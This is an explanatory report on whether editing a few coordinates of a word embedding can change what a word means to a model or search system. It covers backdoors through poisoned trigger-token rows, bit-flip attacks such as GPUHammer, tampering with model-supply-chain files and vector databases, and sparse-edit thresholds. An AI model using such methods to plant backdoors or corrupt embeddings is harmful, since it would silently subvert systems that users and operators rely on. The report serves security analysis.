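# Can changing a few coordinates of a word embedding change what the word means to a model?

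## What is a word embedding, and who could edit one?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word inside a computer program. Each number in the list is a coordinate. Language models, text classifiers and many search systems first turn text into vectors, then do the rest of their processing by arithmetic on them. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a program that has learned something about "cat" can apply part of it to "dog" without a rule connecting the two.

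*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea of representing a word as a vector to the 1950s, when Charles Osgood and colleagues scored words for pleasantness, emotional intensity and control. Their scores made "heartbreak" the vector (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Linguists of the same decade proposed that a word's meaning lies in the words around it. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, uses that principle to learn vectors from running text. It shifts each word's vector towards those of nearby words and away from those of randomly chosen words.

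Unlike Osgood's coordinates, which had names, learned coordinates have no clear interpretation of their own, so the vector for "cat" contains no "animal" number that someone could look up and set to zero. Someone who wants a program to treat "cat" as a different word has to work out which numbers matter, and language models often use a thousand or more per word. How many would have to change depends on what counts as a change of meaning and on what the person can modify.

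### From a token to a vector

A tokenizer, a program that runs before the model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. The model then looks up the rows with those numbers in its embedding table, a matrix with one row per token. *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*, an online lesson, describes a Qwen3.5 model whose table has 248,320 rows of 1,024 coordinates each, or about 254 million numbers.

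Four tokens and four coordinates are enough to show the mechanics. The numbers here are invented.

| Token | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

The model looks up the vector (4, 2, 2, 1) wherever "cat" occurs. A vector that stays the same in every sentence is called a static embedding. Word2vec also produces static embeddings.

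A static vector is the same in every sentence, but a word's meaning can depend on context. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but changing "tired" to "wide" makes "it" mean the road. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, handles this by passing each row through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens in the text, and a small network transforms the result. The output is a contextual embedding, a vector for this token in this sentence. A much simplified attention step might take four fifths of "cat" and one fifth of a neighbouring "truck", which gives (3.4, 1.8, 3.0, 2.2). An edit to the "cat" row would carry through the layers, but the surrounding words also affect the final vector.

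Many models also use the table to choose the next token. The model compares its final contextual vector with every row and scores each token by how well its row matches. Jurafsky and Martin call this reuse weight tying, and the Qwen3.5 model uses it. In these models, editing a token's row affects both how the model processes that token and how likely it is to produce it.

### Measuring closeness

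The simplest way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For "cat" and "dog" it is 4×4 + 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 24. For "cat" and "truck" it is 27, which would make "cat" more similar to "truck" than to "dog". This happens because longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and "truck" is twice as long as the others. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

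Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths. The score is then 24 / (5×5) = 0.96 for "cat" and "dog", 27 / (5×10) = 0.54 for "cat" and "truck", and 10 / (5×5) = 0.40 for "cat" and "car". Scores range from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

To find a word's nearest neighbours, one computes its similarity to every other word in the vocabulary and sorts the results. The neighbours of "cat", nearest first, are dog, truck and car by cosine similarity, but truck, dog and car by dot product. The search systems discussed here similarly turn a query into a vector and return the documents whose vectors are closest to it.

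### What would count as a new meaning?

*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) measures a word's meaning by its neighbours. It considers a "rank attacker", who wants one word to appear high among another word's neighbours, and a "distance attacker", who wants to move a word closer to one set of words and further from another. A search engine operator would care more about which documents a search for the word returns, and a language model user about what the model outputs when the word occurs, and these measures can give different results.

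If someone raises the fourth coordinate of "cat" from 1 to 3, its neighbours stay in the same order. "Dog" is still the nearest, and their cosine similarity rises slightly, to 0.97. But consider a crude classifier that labels a token a vehicle if its fourth coordinate exceeds 2.5. It sorted all four original words correctly, but after the edit it labels "cat" a vehicle.

Conversely, doubling every coordinate of "dog" changes no cosine, because the vector still points the same way. But a dot-product search for "cat" now ranks "dog" first with a score of 48, ahead of "truck" with 27. So a claim about whether an edit changed a word's meaning is incomplete without the measure used.

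Attackers also differ in whether they want to redirect a token or disrupt it. Redirecting a token means making the system treat it as another token of the attacker's choice. In the toy table, setting the fourth coordinate of "cat" to 10 makes "car" its nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for "truck" and 0.75 for "dog". Disrupting a token only means destroying its old meaning. Setting the first coordinate to −20 instead gives "cat" a cosine of −0.71 with "dog", 0.01 with "truck" and 0.10 with "car". "Car" is again the nearest neighbour, because some word has to be, but at 0.10 "cat" is hardly similar to any word in the table. Disruption is easier because many more changes ruin a vector than point it in a particular direction.

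A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model give a chosen output when a trigger word appears and behave normally otherwise. An embedding table suits this well because the model fetches a word's row only when that word occurs. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced only the row of a rare trigger such as "cf" in text classifiers, so predictions on text without the trigger did not change.

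That guarantee does not hold for a language model with tied weights, which compares every row with its final vector at every step. If the final vector is (1, 0, 1, 2), then with the original toy table "truck" has the highest score, 22, and "cat" scores 8. After the edit that set the fourth coordinate of "cat" to 10, "cat" scores 26 and becomes the most likely next token, even though the text had not mentioned a cat.

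### Counting coordinates and measuring distance

A sparse edit changes at most k coordinates of a vector, by any amount, where k is the budget. If v is the original vector and v′ the edited one, the difference δ = v′ − v has at most k nonzero entries. The usual alternative limits the total size of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), but allows any number of coordinates to change.

The two limits rank the same edits differently:

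| New vector for "cat" | Coordinates changed | Distance moved | Nearest neighbour (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 2, 3) | 1 | 2.0 | dog (0.97) |
| (4, 2, 2, 10) | 1 | 9.0 | car (0.83) |
| (−20, 2, 2, 1) | 1 | 24.0 | car (0.10) |
| (0, 0, 3, 4) | 4 | 5.5 | car (1.00) |

Copying the whole "car" row over "cat" gives a perfect match and moves the vector a distance of 5.5. Changing only the fourth coordinate can also turn "cat" into "car", but the match is looser and the move is larger, because the coordinate must be set above 8, a distance of more than 7. The contrast is much greater in a vector of 1,024 coordinates. Adding 0.1 to every coordinate moves the vector by 3.2 and uses a budget of 1,024, while adding 3.2 to one coordinate moves it just as far with a budget of one.

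This matters because most of the research does not measure an edit by how many coordinates it changes. Some of the earlier backdoor work that Yang and colleagues review limits the distance between the altered model and the original. Yang and colleagues hold the length of the row fixed and let every coordinate change, as in the last line of the table, where the old and new vectors both have length 5. Success under either rule shows that rewriting a vector can work, but not whether changing only three coordinates, or thirty, would have been enough.

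### Who can write to what?

**Suppliers of model files.** Anyone who publishes a model can set any value in its embedding table, and developers routinely build on models released by third parties. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024), a survey of the language-model supply chain, lists vocabularies, tokenizers and embedding layers among the components that can carry a backdoor. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign or hash their model binaries. A hash exposes changes made between the publisher and the user, even to one coordinate, but not edits the publisher made before hashing.

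Limiting a supplier to a few changed coordinates is rather artificial, though, because the access needed to change one coordinate also lets the supplier change the whole row or the whole model. A supplier could even redirect a word completely without changing any coordinates (k = 0), by swapping the entries for "cat" and "car" in the tokenizer's vocabulary so that each word is mapped to the other's row.

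**People who can corrupt memory** are limited to small changes by the nature of the attack. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring cells and a stored bit flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the kind of hardware that runs most AI models. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's privileges and a share of the same card, but the memory's error correction must be switched off. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they attacked, and single flips lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent.

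Flipping one bit changes one coordinate, possibly by a lot. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.02 into about 1,311. But the attacker cannot choose the new value, and must also get the victim's data into a memory cell that is prone to bit flips.

Weak cells are plentiful. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards without error correction. One of these, the A6000, had about 114,000. If spread evenly, that would put a flippable bit in roughly every fourth or fifth row of a table with 1,024 16-bit coordinates per token, although flipping many of those bits would barely change the coordinate's value. Error correction repairs single flips, so it blocks the simple version of the attack, but the same team used multi-bit errors to gain privileged control of an A6000 with correction switched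 on. None of this work was aimed at changing the meaning of a word.

Most bit-flip studies on language models have aimed to damage the model. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one well-chosen bit can reduce several models to near-zero accuracy, and that these critical bits are scattered across many layers and parameter types. Because this disrupts the whole model, it provides little evidence about whether a flip could give one token a chosen new meaning. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) argues that single flips deserve particular attention because hitting one vulnerable bit may be easier than hitting several. If so, this attacker can realistically flip very few bits.

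**People with write access to a vector database** can make sparse edits, because they can set any coordinate of a stored vector to any value. The database stores a vector for each document or passage and returns the ones closest to a query. An edit affects what searches return but doesn't change the embedding table of the model that produced the vectors. As with the model supplier, nothing about this access limits them to a few coordinates, since a person who can alter one can usually overwrite the entire record.

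An ordinary user who can only supply text cannot edit individual coordinates. The text determines which rows the model fetches and how attention mixes them. In the simplified attention step above, putting "truck" next to "cat" moved all four coordinates at once, and the user could not set the amounts separately. Text can also alter the stored vectors if it enters the training data. Schuster and colleagues moved words to new neighbours by adding text to the corpora from which static embeddings learn. Even then, training recomputes the whole vector, so the attacker can influence where a word lands but cannot confine the change to k coordinates.

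## How many coordinates must change before a vector points to another word?

In the four-coordinate table, changing one number turned "cat" into "car", but that number was a quarter of the vector. With hundreds of coordinates, the number that must change depends on how large the new values can be, how many other words the system might mistake the vector for, and whether the edited vector is the query or one of the candidates compared with the query.

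A very regular example with 300 coordinates is enough to work all of this out. The calculation is original to this report, but it connects to published theorems about classifiers, discussed later. Both concern edits to a few coordinates. The experiments accompanying the theorems used images, so they are only indirect evidence about words.

### Overtaking the old word

Suppose every word has a vector of 300 coordinates, each either +1/√300 or −1/√300 (about 0.058 in size). The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so every vector has length one and the dot product of two words' vectors equals their cosine similarity. This similarity is the number of coordinates where the two vectors have the same sign minus the number where their signs differ, all divided by 300.

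If the vectors for the old word, u, and the target word, t, are orthogonal (their cosine is 0), they agree in 150 coordinates and disagree in the other 150.

Someone who wants u's vector to pass for t should edit only places where the two disagree, because an edit anywhere else moves both scores by the same amount. Suppose the editor picks k of these places and sets each one to M/√300 with t's sign, so M is the size of the new value relative to the usual one. In units of 1/300, each edited place used to add 1 to the score with u and subtract 1 from the score with t. Now it subtracts M from the score with u and adds M to the score with t. The totals become:

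- score with u: 300 − (M + 1)k
- score with t: (M + 1)k

The target is ahead once (M + 1)k exceeds 150, which means

k > 150 / (M + 1).

The edited vector no longer has length one, but its length is the same in both comparisons, so cosine similarity gives the same order as the dot product.

| Size of new values (M) | Edits needed (k) | Distance moved | Cosine with t | Cosine with u | Unrelated words, out of 100,000, expected to beat t |
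|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sign flips) | 76 | 1.0 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.6 | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0 |
| 9 | 16 | 2.3 | 0.232 | 0.203 | about 1 |
| 150 | 1 | 8.7 | 0.058 | 0.057 | about 23,000 |

The first row is the ordinary rule for error-correcting codes. If two words differ in 150 coordinates, the vector still points to the original word after 74 of them are flipped, ties at 75, and points to the other word at 76. Setting coordinates to zero (M = 0) is never enough, because zeroing all 150 only produces a tie. A single edit works if M is above 149, but it moves the vector about six times as far as copying all of t over u would.

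### One huge edit disrupts but does not redirect

The problem with the single edit, shown in the last column of the table, is that many unrelated words gain as much from it as t does. A word is "unrelated" if its signs are random with respect to both u and t, so about half of these words share t's sign in the edited coordinate. Out of 100,000 unrelated words, about 50,000 gain 150 each.

The other 299 coordinates add a random net amount to each of these words' scores, between −17 and +17 for about two-thirds of them. They add 1 to t's score, bringing it to 151. The 50,000 words average 150, and about 23,000 of them score higher than t. The highest-scoring word is arbitrary, and even its score of around 222 is a cosine of only 0.085.

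A larger M does not help, because it raises the scores of t and all the competing words together. As M grows, the edited vector gets closer to pointing along a single axis, and every word in this vocabulary has a cosine of either +0.058 or −0.058 with that axis.

The edit is very effective at disrupting the original word, though. Some unrelated word should overtake u once M reaches roughly 113, before t does. An experimenter who compared the edited vector only with u and t would see t rank above u at M = 150 and might report a successful redirection. Ranking the full vocabulary would show an unrelated word above both.

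### Singling out the target

To make the vector point to t, the editor must change enough coordinates that no other word matches t in all of them. If the edits are very large, a word with the wrong sign in even one edited coordinate scores far below t. An unrelated word matches t's signs in all k edited coordinates with probability 2^−k, so among 100,000 such words the expected number of matches is about 98 after 10 edits, 0.76 after 17 and 0.1 after 20.

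t has a small advantage over a word that matches everywhere. In the coordinates the editor left alone, t now agrees with the vector k more times than it disagrees. With M = 20, t is the nearest word about 90% of the time after 17 edits and 99% of the time after 20. After 14 edits, another word is nearest more often than not, however large the edits are.

To point to a new word, the edited vector must be closer to it than to the old word or any other word. When each coordinate changes only a little, the old word is the main obstacle. Overcoming it takes 76 sign flips, and by then the vector is much closer to the new word than to the other words. When each coordinate changes a lot, the old word is no obstacle, and the other words set the minimum at about 17 to 20 coordinates.

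The number of sign flips needed is just over a quarter of the coordinates, so a vector of 1,024 coordinates would take 257. The number of large edits needed depends mainly on the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary requires changing one more coordinate. A vocabulary the size of the Qwen3.5 model's would require one or two more large edits than a vocabulary of 100,000. In this example, longer vectors therefore protect well against small edits but very little against large ones.

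All this assumes that most words in the vocabulary are close to orthogonal, as vectors of random signs are. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) analyses computing that represents symbols as random vectors, usually of random signs as here. It proves that with m words of d coordinates, the chance that some pair has a cosine of at least μ in absolute value is at most m² · exp(−μ²d/2). For 100,000 words and 300 coordinates, this gives at least a 99 per cent chance that no pair reaches about 0.43. With 1,024 coordinates, the figure falls to 0.23.

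The same work gives a condition under which a corrupted vector still decodes correctly. For a single word whose vector has length one, the corruption must change the dot product with every word in the vocabulary by less than 1/2 − μ, where μ is the largest cosine between any two words. In this example, setting μ = 0 gives (M + 1)k < 150, the same threshold as before. With μ = 0.43, the condition becomes (M + 1)k < 21, which guarantees correct decoding only up to 10 sign flips. This limit is well below 75 because the guarantee must cover even the closest pair of words.

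### When the edited vector is a stored item

So far the edited vector has been the query, which the system compares with many unedited vectors to find the closest. In a search system, the edited vector may instead be a stored item, competing with other items for a query that the editor does not control. This changes the result because the edited vector's length now affects only its own comparison with the query, instead of every comparison.

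If the system ranks by dot product, the item's length doesn't lower its score. Adding h to one coordinate of the item adds h times the query's value at that coordinate to the score, so a single edit can raise the score without limit as long as the query's value isn't zero. In the example, one edit with M above 149 ranks the item above a rival of length one whose cosine with the query is 0.5. The same edit raises the item's score for about half of all unrelated queries and lowers it for the rest.

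Cosine similarity does have a ceiling. Let q be the query, with length one, and let S be the set of edited coordinates. Write q_S for the part of q in those coordinates, a for the dot product of query and item over the unedited coordinates, and b for the length of the item's unedited part. If z is the list of new values the editor chooses, the cosine is

(a + q_S · z) / √(b² + |z|²).

For a given size of z, the best choice is to point it in the same direction as q_S, which makes the top line a + |q_S||z|. That leaves only the size to choose. Larger values raise the top line, but they also raise the bottom line, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the ratio can never exceed

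√(a²/b² + |q_S|²).

When a is positive, the cosine reaches this maximum at |z| = b²|q_S|/a, and larger edits lower it. When a is zero or negative, the cosine approaches |q_S| but never reaches it.

Suppose the item and the query in the 300-coordinate example start out orthogonal, and the editor changes k coordinates where they disagree. Then a = k/300, b² = (300 − k)/300 and |q_S|² = k/300, so the ceiling simplifies to √(k/(300 − k)).

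| Edits (k) | Best size (M) | Highest cosine possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 1 | 1.00 |

Matching a rival at cosine 0.5 therefore takes 60 edits, and exceeding it takes 61. Matching it with sign flips alone would take 75, so allowing edits of any size saves only 15. In the comparison between u and t, allowing any size reduced the number of edits from 76 to one.

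Items that already resemble the query take fewer edits to promote. For example, 26 edits are enough to raise an item's cosine with the query from 0.3 to 0.5. This may be the more realistic case for an attacker who can choose which stored record to alter.

### Linear classifiers fail after one edit

The comparison between u and t is a linear classifier. It multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses a word by the sign of the total. The weights are the coordinates of t − u, which are zero in the 150 places where the two words agree.

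Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, observed that every linear classifier fails completely if an adversary can change one coordinate by an unlimited amount. (An ℓ₀ attack limits the number of coordinates changed.) They considered the proof easy enough to omit. Changing a coordinate with nonzero weight w by h changes the classifier's weighted sum by wh, so a large enough h with the right sign produces either label.

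The paper gives the resulting error rate as 1/2. But its definition lets the adversary see each input and make the most damaging edit available, so the rate should be 1 for any classifier with a nonzero weight. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label would have an error rate of 1/2.

Linear classifiers fail here even though they are otherwise very good at this task. Delgosha and colleagues assume that the inputs with each label follow a bell-curve distribution. In that setting, a linear classifier is the best possible when there is no adversary, and in many cases it remains the best when the adversary can make only changes of limited total size. It fails when the limit is instead on the number of coordinates changed. Nonlinear classifiers can do better, for example by computing a truncated inner product, which drops the most extreme coordinate products before adding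 up the rest.

Moving a vector to a chosen word in a vocabulary of 100,000 is harder than switching it between two labels. Picking the word with the highest dot product means comparing 100,000 linear scores. Changing one coordinate by any amount can always alter the ranking, but as the crowd of 50,000 showed, it can't in general put a chosen word first.

The number of edits needed also depends on how large each edit can be. If no coordinate could exceed four times its usual size, the editor in the example would need 31 edits to overtake u instead of one. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) reports that two earlier defences for image classifiers also depend on such a limit. Both assume that an adversary changes a limited number of pixels and keeps each new value within a fixed range, and their guarantees disappeared as that range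 was relaxed.

### Do deep networks fail the same way?

Language models and modern classifiers are not linear, so the one-step proof does not apply to them. For deep networks, Delgosha and colleagues rely on *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies networks built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into a huge number of regions and behaves as a linear function inside each.

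The argument starts with a case simpler than a network, in which m flat boundaries (hyperplanes) divide the space into cells. Two points are in the same cell if they are on the same side of every boundary. Twenty boundaries can create more than a million cells. The question is how many coordinates must change to get from any point in one cell to some point in another cell that the attacker chooses.

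An attacker who can change only one coordinate needs one that pushes the input towards the correct side of all 20 boundaries. If the directions are random, each coordinate has a 2^−20 chance of doing this, so the input must have about a million coordinates before a suitable one is likely to exist. The same method of counting sign matches gave 17 to 20 coordinates for a vocabulary of 100,000.

With two changes, the attacker can also adjust the ratio between them, and about 250 coordinates are enough. Shamir and colleagues could not prove this figure, but they tested it on random boundaries. With 250 coordinates, pairs of changes reached about 35 per cent of all possible cells, and the share rose quickly towards 100 per cent as they added coordinates. They also note that two cells can be designed so that moving from one to the other requires changing every coordinate, though their construction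 needs two boundaries per coordinate.

For an actual network with m output scores, one per class, they describe a procedure for turning an input x into something that the network scores exactly like another input y:

1. Move in a straight line from x to y, changing every coordinate, and record the path that the network's m scores follow.
2. Go back to x and freeze all but m coordinates.
3. Adjust those m coordinates so that the scores follow the recorded path. Inside one region this means solving m linear equations with m unknowns, which almost always has a solution.
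4. At the edge of a region the equations change, so solve them again and carry on until the scores match those of y.

The procedure may take thousands of steps, but it changes the same m coordinates each time, so the number of changed coordinates doesn't grow. This would not work if distance were limited instead, because many tiny steps add up. The path can get stuck at the edge of a region when the equations on each side send it back towards the other. One extra free coordinate lets the path avoid this, which brings the count to m + 1.

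The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with images of 784 pixels and ten classes. The network was tiny even for 2019, with one hidden layer of 256 units. Changing the same 11 pixels in different ways made the network classify a "7" as each of the other nine digits. In the published example, all ten output scores match those of the target image to two decimal places. The procedure failed with 10 pixels. Many runs with 11 pixels also stalled, and the successes came from repeating the search up to 1,000 times with random choices.

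The result is limited because the analysis lets pixels take any value from minus to plus infinity, while pixel values in real images are bounded. The analysis also requires complete knowledge of the network, and there is no proof that the search always succeeds. Shamir and colleagues only conjecture that piecewise-linear networks in general should have such weaknesses.

Later papers overstate the 2019 result. Delgosha and colleagues cite it as showing that any piecewise-linear classifier "completely fails", and they repeat the phrase in *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) and *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024). The 2019 paper supports only the narrower claim that about m + 1 changes of unlimited size are probably enough to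 redirect such a network to a chosen class, and one small network behaved that way.

Disrupting a word's meaning may require changing fewer coordinates than turning it into a particular other word. Shamir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which changing one pixel altered a deep network's answer for most of the test images. Any wrong answer counted as a success in that attack.

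If the count applied to words, changing the output of a sentiment classifier with two labels would take changes to about three coordinates. For a language model, the count isn't useful. The argument requires far fewer output scores than input coordinates, but a model with the Qwen3.5 table has 248,320 scores and 1,024 coordinates per token. Matching every score is also much more than an attacker needs, since it would be enough for a single token to have the highest score.

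### What the example leaves out

Real vocabularies contain many words with similar vectors. If u and t have a cosine of c instead of 0, they disagree in 150(1 − c) places, and the threshold becomes k > 150(1 − c)/(M + 1). At a cosine of 0.5, making u point to t requires 38 sign flips, 16 edits at M = 4, or one edit with M above 74, about half the earlier numbers.

Singling out t, on the other hand, becomes harder because words related to t tend to share its signs. A word with a cosine of 0.5 to t has the same sign as t in three quarters of all coordinates, so it matches t in 17 randomly chosen coordinates with a probability of about 0.75 per cent, roughly a thousand times the chance for an unrelated word. This doesn't matter if the attacker would accept a near-synonym, but an attacker who wants exactly t would have to choose coordinates where t differs from related words.

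The counts apply where a system directly compares the edited vector with others, as in a nearest-neighbour search over static embeddings or in a vector database. In a language model, the edited vector first passes through the layers, which could shrink or amplify the edit. The layers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies token vectors by one another. The 300-coordinate example can't show whether the edit would shrink or grow.

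The example spreads each vector evenly over all its coordinates, which is the hardest case for an attacker trying to raise a stored item's cosine similarity to a query. The maximum similarity the attacker can reach depends on |q_S|², the share of the query's squared length in the edited coordinates. In the example, each coordinate holds 1/300 of the squared length, and the attacker needs 60 edits to bring an orthogonal item to a cosine of 0.5. If one coordinate held a quarter, editing it alone could bring the item to at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to it.

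Delgosha and colleagues (2021) study a related case in which the coordinate that carries the most information about the label is also the most vulnerable to attack. A classifier that uses this coordinate can withstand an adversary who changes up to roughly d^(1/3) of the d coordinates, while one that ignores it can withstand up to roughly d^(1/2). With a million coordinates, that is about 100 changes against 1,000. The result holds only as d becomes very large, so these figures are a guide to how the two limits grow.

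When coordinate values differ from word to word, a large edit to one coordinate no longer raises the scores of 50,000 words equally, so it can sometimes redirect the vector to another word. Under the dot product, a large enough positive edit sends the vector to the word with the highest value in that coordinate, and a large enough negative edit sends it to the word with the lowest. With 300 coordinates, such an edit can reach at most 600 words, a small part of any real vocabulary. Whether an attacker can do better depends on how unevenly values are distributed in real embeddings, and in particular on rogue dimensions, which are coordinates so large or variable that they dominate similarity scores.

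## Do real embeddings depend on a few coordinates?

The 300-coordinate example gave every coordinate the same weight. In real embeddings, some coordinates affect similarity more than others, and how much more depends on where the embedding comes from. In language models from 2018 and 2019, one to three coordinates out of 768 often determined how similar two contextual embeddings appeared. In static embeddings, similarity usually depends on more coordinates, and current text embeddings remain useful without half or more of their coordinates.

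All of this evidence comes from removing coordinates, sometimes one and sometimes nearly all of them. None of the experiments tested an adversary who writes false values into a vector, so they are only indirect evidence of how many edits an attack would need.

### One coordinate's share of a similarity score

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate. For two vectors u and v with lengths ‖u‖ and ‖v‖, coordinate i contributes

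CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For the toy vectors "cat" (4, 2, 2, 1) and "dog" (4, 2, 1, 2), the four coordinates contribute 0.64, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08 to the cosine of 0.96. The first coordinate accounts for two thirds of the total.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. They took vectors from every layer of four transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per vector. They also measured two sets of static embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, with 300 coordinates each.

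If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 per cent of the average similarity in the transformers and 0.33 per cent in word2vec and GloVe. A single coordinate supplied 99.0 per cent in XLNet's layer 10 and 99.6 per cent in layer 11. The largest share was about 3 per cent in word2vec and 10 per cent in GloVe. Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. The one in XLNet's last layer has an average value of 180, while the other 767 coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

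A coordinate can be large without affecting which tokens look most alike. If it had nearly the same value for every token, it would raise all the cosines together, and the other coordinates would determine their order. In a second test, Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed from every vector the coordinates with the largest average contributions, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and correlated the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates can explain.

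| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from top coordinate | r² after removing 1 | r² after removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| GPT-2, static | 0.48 | 5.4% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, static | 0.07 | 15.9% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
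| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, static | 0.14 | 72.6% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, static | 0.04 | 30.0% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Removing one coordinate from BERT's layer 11 almost completely changes the pattern of similarities (r² = 0.046 with the original), but removing one from its static embeddings barely changes it (r² = 0.999). In GloVe, the top three coordinates supply about 30 per cent of the average similarity, yet removing them hardly changes the pattern. A coordinate's share of the average similarity therefore doesn't show how much the pattern depends on it, which is why the removal test was necessary.

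GPT-2's layer 11 has three rogue dimensions of about equal size. Removing one leaves r² at 0.967, but removing all three lowers it to 0.352. The paper also lists results for removing five coordinates, but in every layer of all four transformers they match the three-coordinate results to the last decimal, which looks like an error.

An attacker who edits an embedding table changes static embeddings. In three of the four transformers, similarity between these embeddings does not depend mainly on any one coordinate, so the even example is a reasonable first guide to them. In RoBERTa, the fourth, one coordinate contributes 72.6 per cent of the average similarity.

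### Editing a rogue dimension

Published averages for XLNet's last layer give a rough estimate of what changing one coordinate could do there. The rogue dimension typically has a value of 180, while the other 767 coordinates have a combined length of about 21. Two tokens that both have the value 180 there and nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.99. Setting the rogue dimension of one of them to zero would bring the cosine close to 0, and setting it to −180 would bring it to about −0.99.

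This edit would make the token dissimilar to nearly every other token, so it disrupts the vector by changing very few coordinates. It is much less useful for moving the vector towards a particular token, because most tokens share the large value and moving towards or away from it does little to single out a target.

Full stops and the first token of an input may be exceptions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions often take distinctive values for these tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Changing a rogue dimension might therefore make an ordinary word resemble a full stop, but it probably wouldn't make the word resemble a particular noun.

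Few attackers could make such an edit anyway. A model recomputes contextual embeddings each time it reads a text, so the attacker would have to interfere with the running model or find a database that stores these vectors unprocessed.

### Similarity and prediction can depend on different coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate similarity dominate the model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero, for all tokens, in each of the last four layers. They compared the model's probabilities for the missing or next token before and after this change using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and averaged the result over 10,000 predictions.

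The two rankings did not match. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the similarity would suggest.

This could happen if every token's row has about the same value in the rogue coordinate, though they did not test this explanation. The coordinate would then add about the same amount to every token's score. Because the model's choice of the next token depends only on the differences between scores, the coordinate would have little effect on that choice.

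Two vectors can have a cosine near 1 and still lead a model to rank different tokens highest. As an invented example, suppose the final vectors at two points in a text are a = (100, 1, 2) and b = (100, 2, −1), and the rows for two candidate tokens are P = (0.5, 1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0, 1). The cosine between a and b is 0.9995, almost all of it from the first coordinate. The dot products with P and Q are 51 and 52 for a, and 52 and 49 for b, so the model ranks Q higher at the first point and P higher at the second.

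| Edit to a | Cosine with b | Score for P | Score for Q | Model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9995 | 51 | 52 | Q |
| First coordinate from 100 to −100 | −0.9995 | −49 | −48 | Q |
| Second coordinate from 1 to 4 | 0.9994 | 54 | 52 | P |

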